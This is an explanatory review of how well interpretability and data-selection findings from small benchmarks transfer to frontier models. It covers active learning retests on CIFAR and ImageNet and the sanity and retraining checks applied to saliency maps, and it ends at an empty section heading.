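# How often interpretability and data-selection gains on toy benchmarks transfer to frontier models

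## What it means for a research result to carry over to larger models

Machine learning researchers usually test a new method on a *toy benchmark* before anyone applies it at a larger scale. A toy benchmark is a small or synthetic task that takes little enough compute to run many times, such as sorting thumbnail photographs into ten classes or adding numbers on a clock face. *Frontier models* are the most capable models of their time, which leading laboratories train at production scale. A result *transfers* if it still holds at the larger scale.

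Interpretability and data selection research both rely heavily on small trials. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its methods include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to the output; influence functions, which estimate the effect of one training example; and circuits and sparse autoencoders, two ways of breaking a network's computation into readable parts. Data selection means choosing which examples a network trains on. It includes active learning, in which the model picks the examples that people label next; data pruning, which discards part of a training set; and filters for language models' training text. Nearly all of these methods first showed good results on small models or small datasets.

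### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Training begins with random values and corrects them step by step. The *loss* is a single number for how wrong the network currently is. A language model, for instance, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token; its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6. The *gradient* lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a little the other way:

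*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the parameters, ∇*L* for the gradient, and η for the *learning rate*, the size of the step. A learning rate that is too large overshoots, and one that is too small wastes computing time. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting the experimenter fixes before the run. Most small-scale work on language models reports the loss after pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a model to write code or behave as an assistant.

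Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The numbers computed for a particular input are the network's *activations*. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. In a mid-sized language model, one layer may produce about four thousand activations for each token. Much of interpretability consists of reading these lists, for example by looking for a pattern of activations that appears whenever the text is in French. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from one token's activations to another's.

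### Why researchers start small

The most obvious reason to experiment on small models is money. Training takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Developers normally increase the two in proportion, so a model ten times larger costs about a hundred times as much to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university group can try hundreds of variants in the time it takes to get a large run started.

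In a small synthetic task, the experimenter can also check an explanation of the network against the rule used to generate the data, although the network may have found another way to get the same answers. Nobody has such a rule to check against for a production model.

The table gives rough sizes for the models and datasets that come up most often. Leading American laboratories generally don't disclose the size of their models, so the last three rows use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two are from *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models in a range of sizes. The third, the production model, is the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, and *N* in the compute formula counts only those parameters.

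| Model or dataset | Size | Cost or typical role |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | Minutes on a laptop |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 colour training images in 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | Minutes to hours on one graphics processor |
| ImageNet | About 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes | The usual "large" test for image methods |
| One-layer transformer | Up to a few million parameters | Small enough to take apart by hand |
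| GPT-2 (2019) | 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | A standard specimen for interpretability |
| 1-billion-parameter model | *K2-Horizon* 0.9B, 5 trillion training tokens | About 3 × 10²² operations |
| 8-billion-parameter model | *K2-Horizon* 7B, which has 9 billion parameters with its vocabulary tables | Runs on one high-end processor |
| 2026 production model | *DeepSeek-V4*-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active, 33 trillion tokens | About 10²⁵ operations |

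Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). For closed models, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training a 4-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. *DeepSeek-V4*-Pro took five billion times as many.

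### Four senses of transfer

People who disagree about whether a method "scales" are often talking about different things. One may mean that a *finding* from a small model recurs in a large one. Even this can mean several things, because two networks can share a mechanism in different respects. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five: what a component does, where it sits, when in training it appears, how it connects to other components, and what geometric form it takes. The paper tests position and timing on attention heads that look back exactly one token, in nine training runs each of four small research models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, though the larger models developed them earlier and more strongly. Their position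 varied much more. A claim about timing would therefore have carried over from the smallest model to the largest, but a claim about position would have been unreliable. This was an easy case, since looking one token back is simple and useful to any language model.

The *gain* persists if a method still beats a strong baseline by a similar margin on the larger model. A *strong baseline* is the best simple alternative, tuned as carefully as the new method. For data selection, this is often choosing data at random.

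A weaker requirement is that the options rank in the same order on larger models. A developer choosing among ten datasets only needs small runs to identify the best one, even if they poorly predict how much better it will be.

Another sense is *practical use*, meaning that people who train or check production models adopt the method. Adoption doesn't always track the measured gain. Muon is an alternative to AdamW, the standard rule for updating a model's parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that a well-tuned AdamW needed about 1.3 times as much text as Muon to reach the same loss at 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. DeepSeek still trained *DeepSeek-V4* with Muon, citing faster convergence and greater stability. If the 1.1-fold saving held at that size, which is a long extrapolation,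 it would save some 9 × 10²³ operations, about thirty times as many as the entire 0.9B run in the table used.

These senses of "carry over" can diverge widely. Suppose we compare two methods of choosing training images, A and B, with random choice, and score all three by the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80.0 | 90.0 |
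| Method B | 83.0 | 90.1 |
| Method A | 85.0 | 90.2 |

The ranking carries over perfectly, but A's lead over random choice drops from 5 points to 0.2. The large model has less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because A removes a quarter of the errors on the small model and only a fiftieth on the large one. If repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a single pair of large runs will put A ahead of random choice only about two times in three. Detecting the 0.2-point difference at two standard errors would take 18 runs of each, which few can afford at that size. Whether anyone adopts A then depends on how much it costs to run.

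### Why small gains vanish

A weak baseline alone can produce a large gain. Several proposed replacements for AdamW were claimed to be twice as fast. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changed only the learning rate, and made AdamW up to twice as fast. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW.

Small models are easy to tune badly because they are the most sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random and found that 7.9 per cent of draws landed close to the best loss (within 0.1 bits per character) at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The smooth relation between size and loss that researchers use for forecasting was absent when they tried 4 settings per model size, but accurate when they tried 256. They conclude that small experiments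 have a worse reputation than they deserve and that poor tuning explains much of it. This conclusion applies to changes to the model with the data held fixed. Once the data changes, two models with the same loss may differ in what they can do, so the result is more reassuring for interpretability and architecture research than for data selection.

Seed noise is the variation in results between runs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes on one run each. When its researchers repeated a recipe with new seeds, the results varied about twice as much as the error bar papers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), each of three seeds produced a different winner on nine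 of the metrics. That comparison was between close variants of one design, and according to the paper, a single seed should be broadly sufficient when designs differ more. The remedy is to repeat runs and vary more than the seed, because *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the sampling of data and the choice of hyperparameters also change results markedly.

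Selecting data takes compute, which many comparisons leave out. Suppose training on a full dataset takes 100 units of compute. A pruning method that keeps half the data with no loss of accuracy appears to save 50 units, but if scoring the examples took 60, the total is 110. A *compute-matched comparison* gives every method the same total compute, including the compute used to select data. Scoring may still save compute overall if other developers reuse the scores, so a fair comparison also has to state how many training runs use them. Overheads matter most when gains are small. Wen and colleagues count tokens and exclude the extra work per step of optimizers like Muon, which good engineering can keep under 10 per cent. At 1.2 billion parameters, an overhead near that limit would cancel most of the 1.1-fold advantage.

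Researchers can also tune a method to one dataset without meaning to. If they try twenty variants that have no real effect, with the same 0.3-point scatter as before, the best will typically beat the average by more than half a point by luck, and they will publish that one. A method may also fit real features of its benchmark that text scraped from the web lacks, such as CIFAR-10's clean labels and equal class sizes.

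Sometimes, though, the small-model result is correct but the best choice changes with scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports such a reversal in how often to repeat a limited stock of Wikipedia-derived text. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nats (the unit of the loss defined above). If option A beats option B by a margin *m* on the small model, and moving to the large model lowers B's loss by *d* more than A's, then A's margin on the large model is *m* − *d*, and the ranking flips when *d* exceeds *m*. More runs on the small model give a more precise estimate of *m*, but measuring *d* requires a test at a second size.

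### What the published record leaves out

Few published tests use models close to frontier size. The largest model in Trott's study has 410 million parameters, the largest in Lourie and colleagues' 268 million, and the largest in Wen and colleagues' 1.2 billion. Companies can run bigger tests but have little reason to describe them. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports that the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and his team counted papers from 317 AI companies valued at over a billion dollars. More than half of the companies had never led a paper. OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, had eight people with five or more papers. The count omits blog posts and technical reports, where much of the industry's research now appears, so it understates how much research companies publish.

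Outside access only partly fills the gap. Before the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had also sought a say over what reviewers publish, though both companies qualified that account.

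Unpublished results could bias an estimate of the transfer rate in either direction. Laboratories seldom write up methods that failed on large models, which makes the published record look too favourable. But they may also leave out data filters that work at production scale, because those are trade secrets.

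## Active learning on small image datasets and its re-evaluation, 2009–2024

Unlabelled photographs are cheap to collect, but somebody has to say what each one shows, and for a medical scan that person is a specialist. Active learning tries to cut this cost by having the model pick the examples worth labelling. The most common form is *pool-based* active learning. It starts from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and repeats four steps:

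1. Train a network on the labelled set.
2. Use the network to score every example in the pool.
3. Pay people to label the highest-scoring examples, and move these into the labelled set.
4. Retrain, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the network is accurate enough.

Researchers usually simulate the third step by taking a dataset that already has labels, such as CIFAR-10, and hiding each image's label until the method selects that image. The baseline is a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The ClassAct paper also calls its method active learning, but that method prioritises training images that already have labels, to save computation rather than labelling.

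### Three ways to choose

Entropy sampling buys labels for the examples on which the network's prediction is least certain. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, cite a 2009 survey by Burr Settles in calling it perhaps the most widely used rule. The score of an example *x* is

*H*(*x*) = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to class *i*. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes gives one image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Its entropy is 0.39. A second image, with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10, so the second image goes to the annotator. Two close relatives use less of the prediction. Least-confidence sampling looks only at the highest probability, and margin sampling at the gap between the top two. An image with probabilities 0.50, 0.50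 and 0 has an entropy of only 0.69 but a margin of zero, so margin sampling would pick it before either of the others.

All these rules score images one at a time, although each round buys hundreds or thousands of labels. Buying one label at a time isn't practical with neural networks, because a single example barely changes the result and every round requires a full training run. The highest-scoring images in a batch may then be near-copies of one another. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed choosing for diversity instead. Their core-set method looks for the new images *s*¹, at most *b* of them, that achieve

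min over *s*¹ of maxᵢ minⱼ Δ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*), with *j* in *s*⁰ ∪ *s*¹

Here *s*⁰ is the set of images already labelled, and Δ is the distance between two images, usually measured on the network's activations. The aim is to leave no image far from a labelled one. An exact solution takes too long, so the practical version repeatedly adds the image farthest from the labelled set. Sener and Savarese proved that the gap between the loss on the labelled images and the loss on the whole dataset has an upper limit, which grows with the largest distance from any image to its nearest labelled one. The proof assumes that the network fits its labelled images perfectly and covers a different loss function from the one they trained with.

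Committee methods train several networks and select for labeling the examples on which their predictions differ. One measure of disagreement is the variation ratio, 1 − *f*/*N*, where *N* is the number of networks and *f* is the number that predict the most common class. If three of five networks predict "cat", the ratio is 0.4. The drawback is having to train all five networks in every round. BALD uses less compute by running one network many times with random parts switched off and treating the outputs as a committee's predictions. BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity, groups images by the gradients they would probably produce, so that each batch is both uncertain and varied.

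### What the first papers reported

Sener and Savarese found many of the older rules ineffective on convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, and reported that core-set beat them by a large margin on image classification. Papers on uncertainty-based methods soon reported the reverse. By 2024, almost every method had a claim to be the best. Of the methods that *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) retested, only BALD had been introduced without such a claim.

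Published active-learning results were hard to reconcile. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (Munjal, Hayat and colleagues, 2020) compared two papers that had trained on a random 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 under identical settings, and found accuracies 13 percentage points apart. For the core-set method on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, one paper reported about 55 per cent accuracy and another 47. Some of the problems were ordinary errors. According to Gashi, Deng and Elezi in *Deep Active Learning* (2024), the official code for VAAL, which trains a second network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones, mistakenly reported accuracy on the training set. In their own runs, VAAL did not beat random selection.

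### Retests against a stronger baseline

In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) were among the first to reimplement active learning methods and compare them under the same conditions. They found that the methods barely outperformed choosing images at random, and that semi-supervised learning, which also trains on the unlabelled images, improved accuracy far more.

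Munjal and colleagues tested seven methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each method they trained 25 networks, five from each of five different starting sets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points, and after correction for multiple comparisons no method differed significantly from random choice. They then added two forms of regularisation, which stops a network from fitting the quirks of a small training set. One randomly distorts the training images, and the other averages several snapshots of the network. The table compares the accuracy of random choice on CIFAR-10 reported in two earlier papers with the accuracy Munjal and colleagues measured.

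| Share of CIFAR-10 labelled | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice in the core-set paper | 60 | 68 | 71 | 74 |
| Random choice in the VAAL paper | 61.4 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 76.0 |
| Random choice, retested | 69.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| Random choice, retested with regularisation | 79.9 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 |

Models trained with regularisation on 20 per cent of the labels were more accurate than models trained without it on 40 per cent. The evidence against the earlier papers is weaker on CIFAR-100, where their baselines roughly matched the unregularised retest.

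Gains also depended on incidental choices such as the optimizer. In one experiment, one network picked the images and a network of a different design trained on them. With the Adam optimizer, VAAL's images gave 75.7 per cent and random ones 74.1. With plain gradient descent, both did better, but VAAL's images gave 79.6 per cent and random ones 80.1. Munjal and colleagues also ran the largest of these retests, on ImageNet. With a quarter of the images labelled and with regularisation, core-set reached 69.5 per cent and random choice 69.1. They could run each method only once, so the 0.4-point gap is weak evidence of a gain.

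In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), Lüth, Bungert and colleagues listed five common faults in earlier work: testing on too few kinds of dataset, trying only one starting budget, trying only one batch size, leaving the classifier untuned, and ignoring other ways to use unlabelled images. Their own study covered five datasets and three label budgets. They tuned only the learning rate, a penalty on large parameters, and the image distortions, and did so once, before adding any labels to the starting set. With this light tuning, random selection scored higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than recent active learning papers had originally reported for their own methods. In one comparison, tuning helped as much as having five times as many labels. But it also required a labelled validation set five times the size of the starting set.

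Gashi and colleagues got a more positive result when they compared six selection rules, including random choice, using the same training recipe and five trials for each. On CIFAR-10, entropy sampling was about 3 percentage points more accurate than random choice for most of the run. It reached 90.2 per cent accuracy with 9,000 labels, while random choice was still slightly below that with 14,000. None of the more elaborate rules clearly outperformed entropy sampling.

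The strength of the baseline may explain much of this disagreement. Both studies tested CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 10,000 labels in steps of 1,000. Over that range, Gashi and colleagues' accuracies average 78.9 per cent for random choice and 81.4 for entropy, while Lüth and colleagues' average 85.3 and 85.0. With the better-tuned network, entropy had no lead over random choice, though core-set kept a lead of about one point. The studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

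### Random seeds and graphics cards

The seed noise described earlier is especially troublesome in active learning because a slightly different network picks different images, which then change every later network. Ji, Kaestner and colleagues, in *Randomness is the Root of All Evil* (2023), varied one source of randomness at a time across seven methods. Changing the network's initial parameters was enough to swap the ranks of BADGE and entropy, and changing the starting set swapped BALD and another method. With the same seeds and fully deterministic arithmetic, BADGE came out slightly ahead of BALD on one Nvidia graphics card and clearly behind it on another. Random choice still came last on CIFAR-10, so these experiments cast more doubt on the ranking of the methods than on whether they beat random choice, although the significance tests used only three trials each.

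Three trials can also misstate the gain. Werner and colleagues ran margin sampling 100 times on Splice, a small non-image dataset where its true average is higher than that of random choice. When they drew three or five of those runs at a time, as if each draw were a published experiment, some draws put margin sampling below random choice. The averages from draws of 50 runs were close to the true average, so they used 50 runs for everything else.

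Their benchmark covers images, text and tables, and ranks eleven methods alongside random choice and an "oracle" that checks test accuracy before choosing. Over seven datasets, margin sampling had the best average rank of the real methods, at 4.8. Entropy came in at 7.9, random choice at 9.2 and core-set at 9.3. The ranking on images did not hold for other data. Least-confidence sampling was the best real method on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random choice on a table of DNA sequences. Most earlier benchmarks had used only images, so their rankings were a poor guide for labelling other kinds of data. The oracle beat the best real method on each dataset by about 5 per cent on average, so better selections exist.

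### Settings that nobody can tune in advance

A researcher with a fully labelled dataset can try several versions of an active learning method and publish the best, but someone with a new, unlabelled dataset can't. Each version would select different examples to label, and paying to label them all would defeat the purpose of reducing labelling costs. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox.

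In *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023) measured how much active learning depends on the pool ratio, the number of candidates scored in each round divided by the number labelled. They varied only this ratio, using eight scientific problems in which a network predicts numbers, such as the noise of an aerofoil or the drag on a yacht's hull. Each round added 40 labels, so a ratio of 2 means scoring 80 candidates and a ratio of 64 means scoring 2,560. A larger pool contains better candidates, but the highest-scoring ones tend to be similar and repeat the same information. Eight of the eleven methods did worse than random choice at some ratio, and no ratio was best for every problem. A full run used 2,000 labels, so trying all six ratios could have required up to 12,000.

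The three methods that never did worse than random choice all favor examples that are far apart. One of them is a form of core-set, which ranked poorly in the cross-domain benchmark. One possible reason for the difference is that these problems have only 1 to 14 input numbers, so distance between inputs is more meaningful than it is for photographs.

A related risk is that a method that works on a clean benchmark may fail on data with duplicates. When Gashi and colleagues put two or five copies of every image into CIFAR-10, entropy sampling selected the copies too and did worse than random selection. Drawing 10,000 images at random and then taking the 1,000 with the highest entropy fixed the problem. Raw image collections often contain near-duplicates, a difficulty that standard CIFAR-10 barely tests.

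### Text, and datasets that outlive their models

Lowell and colleagues raised a different practical objection. People keep labelled data for years but replace models much sooner, so examples that suited one model may end up training another. They tested three kinds of model on four text classification datasets, used each model to select training examples for itself and for the others, and averaged the results over ten runs.

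The gains were small and erratic even when the same model selected the examples and trained on them. On film reviews, with 20 per cent of the pool labelled, a recurrent network scored 67.0 per cent with examples it had selected, 67.2 with random ones, and 65.1 with examples selected by a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Active learning did better at tagging names of people and places, where every combination of models matched random selection or beat it by at most 1.7 points.

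The objection has since weakened. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) repeats the test with pretrained transformers and finds no significant risk in training one on data selected with another, particularly once the dataset is large. Results still differed considerably between datasets. Pretrained transformers are more alike than a recurrent network and a support vector machine, which may be why data selected with one works for another.

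### Where active learning does beat random choice

Active learning is best suited to datasets with rare classes. ISIC-2019, for example, has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, of which 12,875 show ordinary moles and only 253 show vascular lesions. A random sample of 100 images would contain, on average, about 51 moles and one vascular lesion. A method that selects unfamiliar images therefore has an advantage if the classifier must do well on every class. Lüth and colleagues found larger and more consistent gains on such data, even with small starting sets. Some methods still failed. Entropy sampling, for instance, did worse than random selection on a set of traffic images, half of which were cars. Munjal and colleagues had also found no reliable advantage on an artificially unbalanced version of CIFAR-100.

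BADGE was the safest method in the study by Lüth and colleagues. They describe it as never doing worse than random selection, although their appendix lists a few settings where random selection was significantly better.

Pretrained features also help, mostly for reasons unrelated to selection. With 50 to 500 CIFAR-10 labels, Lüth and colleagues got an average accuracy of 47.2 per cent from random choice and a network trained from scratch. Pretraining the network on the unlabelled images raised this to 81.2, and replacing random choice with BADGE added another 1.6 points. Without pretraining, BADGE and random choice performed about equally. Across all five datasets, though, pretrained networks generally gained less from active learning than networks trained from scratch.

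Uncertainty-based rules need a network good enough for its uncertainty to be informative, so they tend to work better with larger labeling budgets. On CIFAR-100, Gashi and colleagues found that entropy sampling clearly outperformed random choice only after the twelfth round of 1,000 labels. Core-set led in the early rounds but lost its lead later. A project with only a few thousand labels might therefore stop before entropy sampling showed a clear advantage over random choice.

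The price of a label matters as much as any of these factors. In the CIFAR-10 run described above, entropy sampling saved about 5,000 labels but required training the network nine times instead of once. At 5 cents a label, that saves $250 in labeling, which paying an engineer to run the process would soon use up. If a dermatologist had to label the images at $20 each, the saving would be $100,000.

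### Buying labels for language models

Language models meet two of these conditions, because they have pretrained features and often need expensive expert judgements. After pretraining, developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, and train a *reward model* on those preferences to guide reinforcement learning. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists recent uses of active learning in this preference step and in supervised fine-tuning, and extends the method to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

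*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that chooses which answers to send for comparison. Two of its rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which is almost the opposite of choosing pairs predicted to be close. In the paper's experiments, the pipeline matched or beat fixed ways of choosing answers with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. That is a much larger reduction than the image retests found, but it is the best case, reported by the method's own developers. Core-set and its rivals had equally favourable reports before anyone retested them. Companies publish little about how they buy labels, so the extent of practical use in frontier models is unknown.

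Other work tries to replace rules of thumb with guarantees. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a problem-dependent limit on how many comparisons a reward model needs. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) address how to split a fixed budget between correct answers written by people and cheaper judgements about which of two AI-generated answers is better. This choice did not arise in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

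## Saliency maps and the checks run on them, 2013–2026

Saliency maps usually show the important parts of a photograph as bright pixels. Unlike active learning, which can be judged by the accuracy of the network it helps to train, they have no obvious measure of success, because nobody knows in advance what the correct map for a trained network looks like. For several years researchers judged saliency methods largely by looking at the maps.

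### How to compute a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described the simplest method. An image classifier computes a score *S* for each class. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. A saliency map instead holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient of one class's score with respect to the image *I*:

*w* = ∂*S*/∂*I*

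A pixel's brightness is the absolute value of its entry in *w*. For a colour image, it is the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

The gradient misses any feature whose effect has levelled off. If a network is already certain that it has a fire engine in front of it, making the engine slightly redder changes nothing, so the red pixels stay dark. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* to fix this. The method compares the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a black image:

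IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

In practice, the program fades the image in from a black baseline, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The results add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*. Image networks contain many ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by also replacing every negative gradient with zero at these units.

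A network with two inputs is enough to make the three methods disagree. Let

*F* = ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₁ − 2) − ReLU(*x*₂)

The score rises with *x*₁ until *x*₁ reaches 2, then stays level. It falls as *x*₂ grows. The score is 1 at *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, and 0 at the baseline, where both inputs are zero.

| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | The score is already flat in *x*₁ |
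| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 | The slope in *x*₁ is 1 for two-thirds of the path, and 3 × ⅔ = 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | Both terms with a minus sign drop out |

The integrated gradients sum to 1, the change in the score, as completeness requires, but the plain gradients don't. The guided backpropagation values also sum to 1, but only by coincidence, and they don't show that *x*₂ matters.

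### Why the maps convinced people

In saliency maps of photographs of familiar objects, the bright pixels tended to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues measured this by drawing boxes around the bright regions and entering them in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. They got 46.4 per cent of the test images wrong, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, but their network, unlike the winner's, had not been trained on labelled locations. Guided backpropagation later produced cleaner maps.

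A saliency map that shows a crisp outline of a bird may reveal nothing about how the network recognised the bird, because the outline is already in the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in a map from misbehaviour by the model or side effects of altering the image, so they argued for their method from axioms instead.

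### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests that don't require knowing what the correct map looks like. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both tests. The networks ranged from small ones for MNIST to Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier.

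The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once, but the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Multiplying by the input explains much of this, because with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned.

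Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticized the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointing out that an MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it. They built tasks in which a trained network's map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one. It passed on these tasks as clearly as the plain gradient, though Yona and Greenfeld compared only those two methods and relied on example pictures.

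Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score very well on these checks under the usual similarity measure, because two unrelated noise patterns never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they passed. They also found that a ResNet-34's class scores could still correlate with the original ones after one layer was randomised, in which case a faithful map should stay similar too.

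Passing the sanity check is weak evidence. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made a failing method pass by using the gradients for all the labels instead of only the chosen one. Researchers still use the check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that an image transformer designed to be explainable passes it. Later researchers also borrowed its use of a random network as a control for sparse autoencoders.

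### Removing pixels and retraining

If a saliency map identifies the pixels that matter to a network, deleting them should lower its accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this by deleting the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, filling the gaps with the average colour, and training new networks from scratch. As a control, they deleted pixels at random. With 90 per cent of pixels removed this way, the original ImageNet network's accuracy was 0.5 per cent, while retrained networks averaged 63.5 per cent.

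| Pixels deleted (90 per cent of each image) | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 76.7 |
| Ranked highest by guided backpropagation | 70.4 |
| Ranked highest by integrated gradients | 68.2 |
| Ranked highest by the gradient | 66.8 |
| Ranked highest by an edge detector | 65.9 |
| Random | 63.5 |
| Ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 |
| Ranked highest by VarGrad | 10.4 |

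A good ranking should produce low accuracy, so all three standard methods did worse than chance. The two methods at the bottom compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance. The results were similar on a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs.

Part of the failure comes from Hooker and colleagues ranking pixels from the most positive score to the most negative. When they squared the scores first, the standard methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues' original map also ignored the sign, so it is fairest to judge it as barely better than chance.

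The test also favours maps that highlight whole objects over maps that highlight scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so deleting scattered pixels leaves a new network much more to learn from than deleting the whole object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found direct signs of this. Its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but about the same once its maps were smoothed. The paper used the test only on CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. Hooker and colleagues had trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total.

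The ranking of methods can reverse when the network is not retrained. Guided backpropagation came last in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet test, behind the gradient and integrated gradients, but it clearly beat both when Binder and colleagues covered the top-ranked regions with blurred patches and left the network unchanged. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps, which come from learning what to hide from the classifier, pass both the randomisation and retraining tests.

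### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

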